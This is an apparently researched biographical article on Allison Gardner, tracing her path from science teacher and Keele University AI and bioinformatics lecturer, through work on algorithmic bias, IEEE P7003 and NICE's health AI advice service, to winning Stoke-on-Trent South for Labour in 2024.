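# Allison Gardner: from AI lecturer at Keele University to Labour MP

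## Scientific training, school teaching and Keele University

Allison Gardner is a British scientist and Labour politician who has been the MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since 4 July 2024. Before entering Parliament, she taught science in schools for many years, earned a doctorate in bioinformatics (the use of computing and statistics to study biological data such as protein sequences) at about 50, worked at Keele University in Staffordshire, and then advised the NHS on artificial intelligence. Samantha Booth counted seven former teachers among Labour's new MPs in *Former science teacher and her ex-pupil elected as new Labour MPs*, a July 2024 article for the trade paper Schools Week. It is much rarer for an MP to have built and tested a machine-learning model, as Gardner has.

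### Early research and the classroom

Gardner took a BSc at the University of Kent, an MSc with the Open University and a PGCE, a postgraduate teaching qualification, at the University of Leeds. Her first job was in a hospital. In a statement for the Socialist Health Association, a campaign group affiliated to Labour, she said her involvement in healthcare began with a research post at Leicester Royal Infirmary. She did not give the post's date or subject.

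According to Booth, she then spent six years teaching in Leeds and Halifax, and after that taught the English curriculum at an international college in Spain. At Calder High School, one of her Yorkshire schools, she taught science and PSHE (personal, social, health and economic education) to Josh Fenton-Glynn, who became an MP at the same election as she did. Sophie Church interviewed the pair for The House magazine in October 2024 in *He still calls me 'Miss'*. Fenton-Glynn remembered the lessons as fun and said that good teachers tell a story about why something works. Gardner, who admits to being "a bit of a performer", recalled lying on a laboratory table to act out childbirth for a class. She still ranks teaching above every job she has had since.

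How long she taught is less clear. Her candidate statement for the Labour Party says she was a science teacher for over 25 years, and Live Forever Club's *Allison Gardner*, a profile from October 2023, places all of those years in secondary schools. In a November 2024 debate on fines for term-time holidays, she told MPs, "I was a teacher for 30 years" (Parallel Parliament, *Holidays in School Term Time*, 2024).

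Streetguide's *Technology in Public Services* (2024) reproduces Gardner's first Commons speech, in which she gave 1966 as the year of her birth. Allowing for a first degree, a period in Leicester and the PGCE, she is unlikely to have started teaching before about 1988. She was already a university lecturer when she wrote her Socialist Health Association statement, some time after she joined the borough council in 2016 and probably by 2018. She therefore wrote it at most 30 years after she started teaching, and more likely 27 or 28.

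Gardner could have taught in schools for 25 years, but only if she took almost no breaks and kept teaching while she worked on her doctorate. Live Forever Club places the PhD within her school years, while Booth places it after them. If Booth is right and the doctorate took three or four years, ending in 2016, she left school teaching in about 2012 and the total is below 25 years. The 30-year figure almost certainly includes her time at Keele, which is a fair way to count a career in education. It is safe to say that she taught for over 25 years, but the claim that she spent over 25 years in secondary schools is plausible and unproven.

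### A doctorate on proteins that clump

The University of Manchester awarded Gardner a PhD on 12 August 2016 for her thesis, *Characterising and Predicting Amyloid Mutations in Proteins*, which Andrew Doig and Simon Hubbard supervised. Live Forever Club calls this a PhD in molecular biology, while Booth describes it as a specialisation in artificial intelligence. Each is partly right, because the thesis used a database and machine learning to study proteins. Bioinformatics is the right label, and the thesis record includes the keyword "bioinformatic tool".

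A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins fold into a particular shape. Amyloid is protein that has misfolded and clumped into fibres. Rosenberg (2023), in a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes these fibres as highly ordered and links them to a wide range of diseases. The best-known example is amyloid-β, whose clumps are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease.

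Many mutations swap a single amino acid for another, and one swap can be enough to make a protein prone to clump. The new amino acid may hold the normal fold together less firmly, so that sticky stretches of the chain, usually tucked away inside, touch other copies of the protein. It may instead make a sticky stretch stickier, or change how enzymes cut the chain, which the Eisenberg Lab's *Amyloid Protein Profiles* lists as one effect of the harmful mutations in amyloid-β. The swap can also be outside the sticky stretch. In the blood protein β2-microglobulin, a change at position 76 seems to promote clumping through its contacts with a sticky region elsewhere in the chain.

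When Gardner took up the problem, general software tools already estimated whether a mutation was likely to cause disease of any kind, and amyloid tools looked for the stretches of a protein most likely to clump. She wanted a tool that would predict whether a given mutation promotes amyloid.

She began by building AmyProt, a database covering 32 human proteins that form amyloid in disease. It held 488 mutations and polymorphisms (variants that are fairly common in the population), 316 of which she classed as amyloid. She then described each one with numerical features. Sixty-six showed where in the protein the change fell, such as whether it was close to a segment that crosses a cell membrane. Another 366 used AAindex, a public collection of numerical scales for amino acids, to measure how far the swap moved the protein along each scale. Alanine, for example, fits well in an alpha-helix,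 a common spiral shape in proteins, while proline tends to break one, so swapping alanine for proline produces a large drop on the helix scale.

The data had 432 features for 488 variants. With nearly as many features as variants, patterns turn up by chance, so Gardner used machine learning to cut the features to 18.

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. Here each example was a variant, with its feature values and the known answer, amyloid or not. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings to match the known answers as often as possible. A good match at that stage is weak evidence that the rule works, because the program may in effect have memorised the examples. The researcher therefore has to test it on cases that were left out of training and whose answers are already known.

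Gardner's predictor, AmyPred, combined five such programs, called classifiers. She pooled their predictions in two ways, by majority vote and by averaging the probability each assigned to "amyloid".

She found that a significant share of the amyloid mutations lay in regions that tend to clump, but most lay outside them. The mutations were associated with certain patterns in membrane-crossing helices, such as two glycines separated by any three amino acids. They also lowered the protein's tendency to form helices, compared with other disease mutations and with harmless variants. A tool that searches only for regions that tend to clump would therefore miss most of the amyloid mutations.

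She then validated AmyPred on 47 mutations from three proteins, 27 of them amyloid and 20 not. It classified 70% correctly by majority vote and 71% by average probability. Always answering "amyloid" would have scored 57%, so the model got about six more right than a rule that knows nothing. Because plain accuracy flatters lazy rules of that sort, Gardner also gave the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

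$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and TN count the amyloid and non-amyloid mutations that the model classifies correctly. FP counts the non-amyloid mutations it labels as amyloid, and FN counts the amyloid mutations it misses. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. AmyPred scored 0.40 by vote and 0.41 by average. Gardner compared this with 0.37 for SIFT and 0.36 for PolyPhen, two general disease predictors, and 0.13 for MetAmyl, which predicts amyloid regions. These comparison scores also appear to be MCC values, since an accuracy of 0.13 would be far worse than guessing.

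AmyPred's lead over MetAmyl is large and fits Gardner's finding about where the mutations lie, but its lead over the general tools is tiny. A model that correctly identifies 19 of the 27 amyloid mutations and rules out 14 of the other 20 has an accuracy of 70% and an MCC of 0.40, the same as AmyPred's. If it missed one more amyloid mutation, its MCC would fall to 0.36, level with PolyPhen's. With only 47 cases, the margin of error on the 70% is also about 13 percentage points either way. By Gardner's account, AmyPred was the first tool made purely to predict amyloid mutations. It probably did better than chance, but these results don't show whether it did better than SIFT.

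She finished by running AmyPred on mutations in p53, a protein that normally suppresses tumours. The work seems never to have become a journal article. Other researchers continued to work on the problem. Rosenberg reversed the approach, using disease mutations to look for proteins not yet known to form amyloid, and Galanis, Apostolakou and colleagues (2025) were still studying single-letter genetic variants in amyloid-forming proteins nearly a decade after her thesis.

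### Posts at Keele

Gardner's job titles at Keele are inconsistent, mostly because they survive in outdated speaker biographies. In her Socialist Health Association statement, she described herself as a university lecturer in health informatics but did not name the university. The first firm date is the summer of 2019. Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House* lists her as a lecturer in the School of Computing and Mathematics, while Horton (2019), in the Chatham House podcast *Undercurrents Summer Special*, introduced her as a lecturer in bioinformatics.

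Response-ability.tech's *Allison Gardiner*, a conference biography that misspells her name, gives two accounts of Gardner's job at Keele in 2020. The heading lists her as programme director of the data science degree apprenticeship. The paragraph below it describes her as a teaching fellow and programme director of the Science Foundation Year, who taught bioinformatics and supervised PhD and third-year students. Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner*, from July 2020 or later, gives only the second account. Most likely she ran the foundation year first, took over the apprenticeship around 2020, and left an old paragraph in circulation. Her byline on *Don't write off algorithms*, an article from September 2020, was "Lecturer in Computer Science". This may well be the same job as "teaching fellow", since people outside universities seldom distinguish the two titles.

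A foundation year prepares students for a science degree when they lack the usual entry qualifications. A degree apprentice has a paid job, spends part of the working week studying and earns a full degree, while the employer and the government cover the tuition fees. In data science, the apprentice might be an analyst at a firm or a council who learns statistics and programming at Keele and uses them straight away at work. Gardner was still directing the programme when she gave her *Socitm presentation*, a keynote to a society for public-sector technology staff, no later than October 2021.

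By March 2023 Gardner was a senior research fellow at Keele. That October, Live Forever Club listed the fellowship as honorary, alongside her main job as an AI adviser at NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Honorary posts are normally unpaid. The blurb for Wilkins's *Dr Allison Gardner MP interview*, a podcast released after her election, describes her as still teaching data science at Keele and working at NICE, but it reads like an old biography with "MP" added. In October 2024 Gardner told Church that lecturing was one of her past jobs, so her teaching at Keele had ended by then. It is unclear whether she has kept the honorary title.

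### Machine learning and algorithmic bias

At Keele her research moved from using machine learning to predict disease towards studying which people such predictions fail. *Allison Gardner*, an undated profile by the AI auditing group ForHumanity, lists algorithmic bias first among her interests. This is systematic unfairness towards some groups of people in a computer system's outputs, arising from its data, design or use. By the time of the profile, she had also co-founded the network Women Leading in AI.

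A good overall score can mask it. For example, a hypothetical model screens 1,000 patients for a disease, with 900 in group A and 100 in group B. One in ten of each group is ill.

| | Patients | Ill patients caught | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 81 of 90 | 783 of 810 | 96% | 10% |
| Group B | 100 | 4 of 10 | 87 of 90 | 91% | 60% |
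| Everyone | 1,000 | 85 of 100 | 870 of 900 | 95.5% | 15% |

The model correctly classifies 95.5% of patients overall and 91% of those in group B, but an ill person in group B is six times as likely to go undiagnosed as an ill person in group A. The accuracy figures don't show this gap because most people are healthy. A model that classified everyone in group B as healthy would be 90% accurate for that group.

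This can happen without anyone intending it. Training rewards the program for reducing its total number of errors, and if the training data have the same mix as these patients, nine in ten examples come from group A. If the disease looks different in group B, a rule that fits group A but fails group B still makes few errors overall. Larger datasets do not fix this when the records themselves are skewed. Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI is not neutral* describes a 2022 analysis of more than 5 million research articles that found wide disparities in scientific publishing, and language models are trained on scientific writing.

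Design and use also matter, as Gardner discussed in her talk for the 2020 Response-ability.tech conference. Many models produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as ill. In the example, a lower threshold would catch more of group B's missed patients but cause more false alarms in both groups. Gardner argued for examining such thresholds, the design of the interface and whether the person overseeing the system has a meaningful part in the decision, as well as the data and the algorithm.

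She also blames the make-up of the teams. In *Dr Allison Gardiner*, a Response-ability.tech interview from before the conference, she called diversity "one of the fundamental reasons" for the errors behind algorithmic bias, meaning the lack of it in technology. The worked example gives this some support, because someone has to think of splitting the results by group, and a person from group B may be quicker to do so. But any team, mixed or not, would miss the gap if it looked only at the 95.5% and find it if it checked each group. The check also needs enough patients to be reliable, since with only ten ill patients in group B, one more correct diagnosis would raise the share caught from 40% to 50%.

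## Women Leading in AI, technical standards and the regulation of health AI

### Women Leading in AI

Gardner also campaigned on who builds AI while she was teaching at Keele. In 2018 she and Ivana Bartoletti, who advises businesses on privacy and AI, co-founded Women Leading in AI (WLinAI), a network that aims to bring women into decisions about how to build and govern the technology. RegHorizon's short biography, *Ivana Bartoletti*, dates the launch to May and describes the members as scientists, industry leaders and policy experts.

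The network wanted binding rules as well as more women involved in AI. *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), a press report preserved by 7wData, describes Bartoletti urging politicians to "get a grip" on AI. It also mentions a social network that showed some job adverts only to men, and Bartoletti's complaint about the subservient female voices of virtual assistants. An audit could catch the advert problem by comparing who saw the adverts. The voices are the better argument for changing who designs AI, because the assistants work as their designers intended and would pass any accuracy test.

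Sources give two dates for WLinAI's main publication, *10 Principles of Responsible AI*. RegHorizon dates it to 2018. *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*, by Best Practice AI, a consultancy that attended the launch in Parliament, dates it to 2019. The press coverage is also from 2019, so that is the more likely date.

The ten principles were proposals for law and policy. The first was to regulate the deployment of AI in the way that governments regulate medicines. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe and works before selling it, and has to keep reporting side effects afterwards. The main attraction of the comparison is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It works less well for updates, because a developer may change a model every few weeks, while a drug stays the same molecule for decades. Regulators would need a rule for which changes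 require a new trial.

WLinAI also wanted a new regulatory body to work alongside the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The new body would audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines. Organisations whose AI significantly affects individuals would have to carry out algorithmic impact assessments, structured reviews of whom a system could harm and how. Public bodies using AI for certain purposes would have to tell citizens that a machine had made a decision, how the decision was reached, and what would need to change to get a different result.

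Four of the ten proposals were about jobs and skills. Employers would publish the effect of AI on their workforce, offer retraining to people whose jobs they automate, and pay into a digital skills fund for anyone they could not redeploy. A national skills audit would shape a training programme, with a particular effort to bring young women into technology.

The weakest idea was a "Certificate of Fairness". Industry would define the criteria, and certified companies would display a quality mark and get reduced legal liability. This would let companies set their own test while reducing what they owe to the people they harm. If the test measured only overall accuracy, a model that performs badly for a minority group could pass it, and the people harmed would have a weaker claim. Having the proposed regulator set the criteria instead would resolve much of this objection.

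According to Best Practice AI, speakers at the launch included the Labour MP Jo Stevens, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones and Roger Taylor of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on AI. In July 2019, Gardner spoke on a panel at the Gender and Growth Forum at Chatham House, the foreign affairs think tank. Keele University says the event supported the work of Women 20, a group that lobbies the G20 governments. Gardner told the university that AI had many advantages but that women were "most likely to be negatively affected" if organisations introduced it in a biased way.

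It is harder to show that WLinAI changed any law. RegHorizon says tech leaders and international institutions backed many of the recommendations, but it says so in a publicity biography and doesn't name the leaders or institutions.

### IEEE P7003 and impact assessments

Developers can do little to avoid bias without a method for finding it. Gardner helped to write one as a member of the working group on P7003, a draft standard on algorithmic bias from the IEEE, the engineering body best known for the Wi-Fi standards. The group first met on 5 May 2017, according to *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations (P7003)*, a page by UnBias, a British research project that took part.

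Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018) explained the draft standard in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* using the example of an online retailer building a product recommender. Early on, the developer lists the likely groups of customers and looks for any who need special consideration, such as people with visual impairments. When assembling the test data, the developer checks that it contains enough of each group. The developer also writes down every criterion the recommender uses, why it is relevant, and why it is legally and socially acceptable. Finally, the developer sets limits on use. A recommender tested on adults buying clothes, for instance, would need more tests before the retailer used it to sell toys to teenagers.

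The draft accepts some differences in treatment, since a recommender that showed everyone the same products would be useless. Koene and colleagues count a bias as unjustified when the developer gives no operational reason for the criterion behind it, and as inappropriate when it is legally or morally unacceptable where people use the system. The second test matters because the first is easy to pass. An insurer can give a sound commercial reason for pricing by postcode, but if postcode is closely correlated with ethnicity, the prices may still be unacceptable.

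In early 2018 the group had 78 participants, who worked together in monthly conference calls. Of the 39 who gave a location, 26 were in North America or Western Europe. Koene and colleagues admitted they had not resolved this imbalance. They expected the whole process to take two and a half to three years.

The standard, IEEE 7003-2024, took more than seven years to complete. The IEEE board approved it on 11 December 2024, and it was published on 24 January 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It is free to download. It centres on a "bias profile", a file in which the developer records each decision about bias from the system's first design to its retirement. *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that developers should keep checking for drift after launch. Data drift is a change in the cases a system handles, such as when a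 hospital starts to serve an older population. Concept drift is a change in what the data mean, such as when a new treatment makes a once-dangerous test result much less worrying.

The standard is voluntary, so its effect depends on customers and regulators asking for it. DLA Piper suggests that companies could use parts of it to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which may be its main use.

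It is unclear how much of the P7003 standard Gardner wrote. UnBias lists her as one of six authors of a paper on data privacy law and algorithmic decisions, presented at an AI ethics workshop in December 2018. P7003 had a planned section on legal frameworks, and she most likely worked on that. She was already an MP when the standard came out. According to ForHumanity, she has also worked on AI standards with ISO and BSI, the international and British standards bodies, and advised companies on developing impact assessments.

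Her Response-ability.tech biography describes P7003 as a framework for those assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) is a good guide to how one would run in practice. The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, designed a process for companies and researchers who wanted scans from a proposed NHS image library. Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train software that spots lung cancer:

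1. The team answers written questions about what the software is for, who could benefit, and who could come to harm if it fails.
2. NHS staff screen out unsuitable applications.
3. The team presents the project to a panel of patients and members of the public, who suggest harms it has missed.
4. The team rewrites its answers in the light of that discussion.
5. A data access committee reads the assessment and decides whether to release the images.
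6. The NHS publishes the assessment, and the team revises it if the software or its use changes.

At the fifth step, under the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), a team that has not completed the assessment does not get the data. NHS England's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) calls this process the first known detailed proposal of its kind in healthcare. techUK's *Event round-up* reports that, at around that time, there was no standard method for such assessments and only Canada had used them in practice. So when WLinAI asked Parliament in 2019 to make these assessments compulsory, hardly anyone had tried them.

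Without an outside check, an assessment can become a form that a company fills in about itself. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights, warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures. P7003 is open to this criticism because the developer writes the justifications and keeps the file. The NHS process is less open to it because patients question the team and a committee can refuse.

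### Public-sector algorithms and the AI Infomark

By September 2020 Gardner was defending algorithms as well as criticising them. That summer, after the pandemic cancelled exams, an algorithm had set students' grades, which the government abandoned after a public outcry. The Home Office had also dropped a tool for sorting visa applications. In *Don't write off algorithms*, Gardner argued that the technology was not good enough for high-risk decisions like these, but that public bodies could still do a lot of good with it where the risks were low.

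She gave five main examples. Glasgow was trialling street lights that respond to noise, air pollution and footfall. Liverpool was working on traffic signals that clear a path for ambulances, aiming to cut journey times by up to 40%. National Grid used drones and AI to inspect 7,200 miles of overhead power lines, and the driver licensing agency, the DVLA, had a chatbot for customer enquiries. The agency that oversees MOT tests, the annual roadworthiness checks on cars, used risk scores to decide which garages to inspect, and Gardner wrote that this had halved enforcement visits.

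The power lines are a strong example, because an engineer can check a suspect cable and nobody loses a right if the software is wrong. The garages are a weaker example, because a high score sends inspectors to somebody's business and so affects individuals. Halving the visits is an improvement only if the inspectors still find the bad garages. The ambulance figure was a target, so it is not yet evidence that the system works.

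Gardner thought that guidelines had failed to prevent the government's mistakes and that legislation was too slow, so she wanted "quicker nudges". Her proposal, from WLinAI, was an AI Infomark on any government website, app or document that relied on AI. The mark would link to an account of how the system worked, its likely impact and its risks. People could then challenge a decision, and officials who expected a challenge would take more care. The proposal was a milder version of the 2019 demand for a legal duty to explain decisions.

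The two scandals of 2020 give the idea mixed support. Visa applicants had little way of knowing that software was sorting them, and a mark would have told them. But students already knew that an algorithm had set their grades, and publicity got the decision reversed only after the results had gone out.

In November 2021 the British government introduced something similar, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It is a template on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools, with a short summary for the public and a longer technical section. In February 2024 the government said that central departments would have to use the standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had been slow to do so, with only 33 records online in January 2025.

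These records contain the information that Gardner wanted behind the mark, but no mark directs people to them. They are in a central collection on the government's website, so a person has to suspect that an algorithm was involved and then look for the record. Publishing them is not compulsory for councils or private companies, which excludes three of her five examples. The scheme is therefore an incomplete test of the Infomark, though its slow start suggests that a voluntary mark would have fared badly. A compulsory mark might now appear on nearly every government letter, because so much office software includes AI, and people would learn to ignore it as they ignore cookie notices. It would probably work better if it appeared only where AI had influenced a decision about the reader.

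Gardner also looked for ways to influence AI systems earlier in their development. In 2021 she and four co-authors published *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* in the journal AI and Ethics, arguing that the bodies that fund AI research share responsibility for what it produces. They proposed that grant applications include a "Trustworthy AI Statement" and that funders check during the project whether the researchers are keeping to it. Funders can do this without a new law, and researchers have a strong reason to comply. The proposal does not cover companies that pay for their own research, and applicants may soon start reusing the same statement in every application.

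Her 2022 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, *Responsibility, Recourse, and Redress*, discusses what its subtitle calls the "three R's" of AI ethics. If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, responsibility means having to answer for the mistake. Recourse, in computer scientists' usual sense, means something the applicant could change to get a different answer, such as paying off a credit card. Redress means putting the harm right, for example through compensation. WLinAI had already asked for recourse in 2019, when it said public bodies should tell people what would change a decision.

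### NICE and the AI and Digital Regulations Service

By 2020 Gardner also had a say in which health AI received public money. Finding Ada lists her as a panel member for the Artificial Intelligence Health and Care Award, which funded the testing and early use of AI in the NHS. She later worked at NICE as a senior scientific adviser on AI.

Such an adviser helps work out what evidence NICE should require before it recommends an AI product. An accurate product may still be a poor buy. Software that finds more lung tumours, for example, is of little benefit if the extra tumours would never have caused harm, or if the hospital has no surgeons free to remove them. Gardner later told MPs that she had worked for the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which was probably all or most of her job at NICE.

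Four bodies run the service, which began around 2021 as the multi-agency advisory service. Each covers a different part of the rules, as the lung cancer software shows:

| Body | What it does | What the company might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Regulates medical devices, including software | Is our software a medical device, and in which risk class? |
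| Health Research Authority | Reviews and approves health research | Do we need approval to test it on old scans? |
| NICE | Assesses benefits and value for money | What evidence will the NHS want to see? |
| Care Quality Commission | Registers and inspects care providers in England | If we report on scans ourselves, do we have to register? |

The service's website has guidance that follows a product from first idea to use in clinics, and the company can send in any question the guidance doesn't answer. The website also has separate pages for hospitals that are thinking of buying AI. The service only gives advice, so the company still has to apply to each regulator for any approvals it needs.

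Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) reproduces a debate on a cyber-security bill in which Gardner drew on this work to argue that 12 months was a tight timetable for planning a single channel for reporting cyber incidents. She said it had been "incredibly difficult" to bring the regulators together and that "three years on we were still ironing out all the glitches". She added that regulators tend to be very confident about their ability to share information. The three years probably run from the start of the project, not from her arrival. This is one insider's recollection, but the difficulty is easy to believe because the four bodies have separate legal duties, and a change to a product can matter a great deal to one of them and not at all to another.

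Even a product with every approval can do harm if a hospital uses it badly. Gardner had been making this point since before she joined NICE. In a 2020 interview, summarised in her biography for the Response-ability.tech conference, she advised investors in health technology to ask about a company's team as well as its product. In her talk for the conference, she also covered working procedures, regular audits and the effect on staff, and ended by asking why anyone had chosen AI for the problem at all. In 2025 she similarly told Wilkins that technology was no "cure-all" and that simpler solutions sometimes do more for patients.

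She also told Wilkins that the NHS is slow and inconsistent in adopting new technology. Before using a product that handles sensitive patient data, an NHS body has to complete a data protection impact assessment, which covers the risks to people's privacy. She said one body might approve a technology in a week while another takes more than a year to approve the same one, but gave no figures for how common such delays are. She wanted a national framework to make approvals more consistent, and better checks on products once they are in use. The two requests fit together because a hospital can safely approve a product faster if it knows that someone will notice when it goes wrong.

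Her warning about skills has held up best. In the 2020 interview she said the NHS must hold on to its senior clinicians and prevent "deskilling". Doctors learn to read scans by reading thousands of them. If software does most of the reading, fewer doctors will be able to tell when it is wrong, and having a doctor check its results will do little to catch errors.

Five years later Budzyń and colleagues published evidence for this in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, and compared examinations done without it before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. The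 doctors were experienced, which makes the result worse than Gardner feared. Keeping senior clinicians will not be enough if they lose the skill too, and hospitals may have to make them work without the software sometimes.

Gardner left NICE between October 2023 and September 2024, most likely around the general election of July 2024. She described her NHS work as a previous role in her first Commons speech, in September 2024. Profiles that still list the job as current are out of date. Wilkins says in the recording of their interview that she "has also served" as an adviser, and she talks about her time in the NHS in the past tense.

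## From borough councillor to MP for Stoke-on-Trent South

### Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council

Gardner entered elected politics in May 2016, three months before Manchester awarded her doctorate. She won a seat for Labour in Chesterton ward on Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council, whose area borders Stoke-on-Trent and includes Keele. Teale's *Chesterton Ward*, a page of the Local Elections Archive Project, lists 586 votes for her, or 44.8%. Mark Barlow of UKIP, which campaigned to leave the EU, came second with 413, and three other candidates shared the remaining 309. Labour could not take the ward for granted, since UKIP had won another of its seats in 2014, beating Gareth Snell, later MP for Stoke-on-Trent Central, by 54 votes.

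Gardner was elected as a councillor in 2016, although Who Can I Vote For, a website that lists election candidates, marks her as "not elected". The ward was choosing one councillor that year and she came first. She signed her statement for the Socialist Health Association as the councillor for Chesterton, and a committee chair's report to Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council proposes her for a role representing the borough, though it misspells her name. The website's local results go back only to 2016, so probably nobody filled in the winners for its earliest year.

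New ward boundaries took effect in 2018, and Gardner stood in Crackley and Red Street, which had two seats. *Crackley and Red Street Ward*, by Teale, lists her first of five candidates, with 566 votes. Her Labour running mate, Sarah Pickup, took the second seat with 491, only 15 more than the best-placed Conservative. Because each person could vote for two candidates, Teale calculates Gardner's 47.9% share from the votes for each party's leading candidate, rather than from all the votes cast.

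Gardner did not stand at the next election, in May 2022. Teale lists no by-election in the ward before then, so she almost certainly served the full four years, for a total of six on the council. Labour lost one of the ward's two seats at the 2022 election. Its candidate Claire Radford tied with the Conservative Lilian Barker on 470 votes, and Barker won when the returning officer drew lots.

Gardner joined the council's Health and Wellbeing Scrutiny Committee as soon as she won her seat. An English council's cabinet, a small group of councillors, takes most of the council's decisions. Scrutiny committees question those decisions and look into local problems. The law bars cabinet members from scrutiny committees, so Gardner cannot have been in the cabinet in her first years as a councillor.

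A borough committee has little power over the NHS. In Staffordshire, the county council was formally responsible for scrutinising health services, and its health committee included members from the boroughs. The chair proposed Gardner as second substitute on that committee, wanting two substitutes because of work commitments and clashes with borough meetings. The post was minor, but the county committee could call in NHS managers and formally object to large changes in local services.

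### Health campaigns and Labour roles

The clinical commissioning group, which then planned and paid for local NHS care, was already trying to close community hospitals in North Staffordshire. Gardner chaired the campaign to save one of them, Bradwell Hospital. Her group joined others in the area to form NHS Care for All, which arranged a meeting in Westminster with Labour's shadow ministers and local health managers.

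Community hospitals mostly look after people who no longer need a large hospital but cannot yet manage at home. If their beds close and nothing replaces them, those patients stay in the large hospital, and new patients wait in A&E for a bed. Gardner was worried about the Royal Stoke, the area's main hospital, which she said already had some of the worst problems in the country. Managers who close these beds usually argue that older people lose strength quickly in hospital and recover better at home with visits from nurses and carers. They may be right about many patients, but the plan works only if the nurses and carers are in place before the beds close.

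Gardner also proposed that the council take up the Mental Health Challenge, a national scheme in which a council names one of its members as its mental health champion. The champion has no budget or power over services. Councillors passed her motion unanimously, partly because the scheme costs almost nothing.

Her statement for the Socialist Health Association shows how far left her views on the NHS were at the time. She called for a national drive to get the NHS Reinstatement Bill before Parliament, writing that "we cannot wait for a Labour Government". Campaigners had drafted the bill to end the NHS's division into bodies that buy care and bodies that compete to provide it. She also complained about the Capped Expenditure Process, which NHS leaders introduced in 2017 to make the areas with the largest expected overspends cut their plans to fit a fixed limit. She must have written the statement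 between then and May 2018, when her Chesterton seat ended.

The statement reads like an application for a post in the association, since she describes herself as a strong campaigner and says her area needs representation. She doesn't name the post, and calling her an officer based on this statement would be a guess.

Her other Labour activities were closer to her work on technology and women in AI. She was involved in Labour Digital, a group of party supporters interested in technology policy, and in the Jo Cox Women in Leadership programme. The Labour Party and the Labour Women's Network set up the programme to train women who want to stand for office or lead in the party, and named it in memory of Jo Cox, the MP murdered in 2016. Labour later selected Gardner for Stoke-on-Trent South, next to the borough where she had been a councillor.

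### The 2024 election

Stoke-on-Trent South dates from 1950 and covers the south of the city. It includes Longton, which grew up around pottery factories and is now badly deprived, and Trentham, an affluent suburb. Labour held the seat for its first 67 years, with Ellis Smith, Jack Ashley, George Stevenson and Rob Flello as its MPs. Jack Brereton won it for the Conservatives in 2017 by 663 votes and held it in 2019 by 11,271.

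Gardner is the first woman to represent Stoke-on-Trent South, but the constituency it replaced, Stoke, had two women MPs in a row. Cynthia Mosley sat for Labour from 1929 to 1931, and Ida Copeland sat for the Conservatives from 1931 to 1935.

Before the 2024 election, a national boundary review moved Fenton and other northern parts of the seat to Stoke-on-Trent Central. The seat gained Barlaston, Blythe Bridge and a stretch of countryside from Stone, which the review abolished. The Conservative Bill Cash had represented Stone since 1997, so the change made Gardner's task harder. In 2019 the Conservatives had led Labour by 28.5 percentage points on the old boundaries, and they would have led by an estimated margin of about 33 points on the new ones.

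Gardner won the seat on 4 July 2024 with 14,221 votes (34.7%), a majority of 627, according to UK Parliament's *Allison Gardner Elections won*. Brereton came second with 13,594 (33.2%), and Michael Bailey of Reform UK came third with 8,851 (21.6%). The Liberal Democrat Alec Sandiford received 1,577 votes, the independent Asif Mehmood 1,372, the Green Peggy Wiseman 1,207 and another independent, Carla Parrish, 120.

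The Conservative vote collapsed, while Labour's grew only a little. Compared with the estimates for 2019, Brereton's share fell by 29.3 points and Labour's rose by 5.1. Reform had not stood in the seat in 2019, when it was called the Brexit Party. The totals can't show how individual people switched, but the four most recent elections show how much the division of votes on the right matters here:

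| Election | Labour | Conservative | UKIP or Reform | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 39.2% | 32.7% | 21.2% | Labour, 2,539 |
| 2017 | 47.5% | 49.1% | Did not stand | Conservative, 663 |
| 2019 | 33.7% | 62.2% | Did not stand | Conservative, 11,271 |
| 2024 (new boundaries) | 34.7% | 33.2% | 21.6% | Labour, 627 |

Flello lost in 2017 with 47.5% of the vote, and Gardner won in 2024 with a share nearly 13 points lower. Labour won the two elections in which a party to the right of the Conservatives took a fifth of the vote, and lost the two in which no such party stood.

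Gardner would have lost by one vote if 314 of her voters had chosen Brereton instead. She would also have lost if one in 14 of Bailey's voters had backed Brereton. Even if most of Bailey's supporters would otherwise have stayed at home, the Conservatives would have needed only a slight lead over Labour among the rest.

Turnout was 59.7%, so about one registered voter in five chose Gardner. Her best source of extra votes at the next election is probably the 4,156 people who backed the Liberal Democrats, the Greens or Mehmood, though not all of them will see Labour as their second choice. Reform may also replace the Conservatives as her main opponent. Its candidate, Bailey, finished 5,370 votes behind her, but in May 2025 the party won control of Staffordshire County Council, which covers the towns and villages that joined the seat in 2024. If Reform wins most of the remaining Conservative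 vote, Labour would need far more than 34.7% to keep the seat.

### The first speech in the Commons

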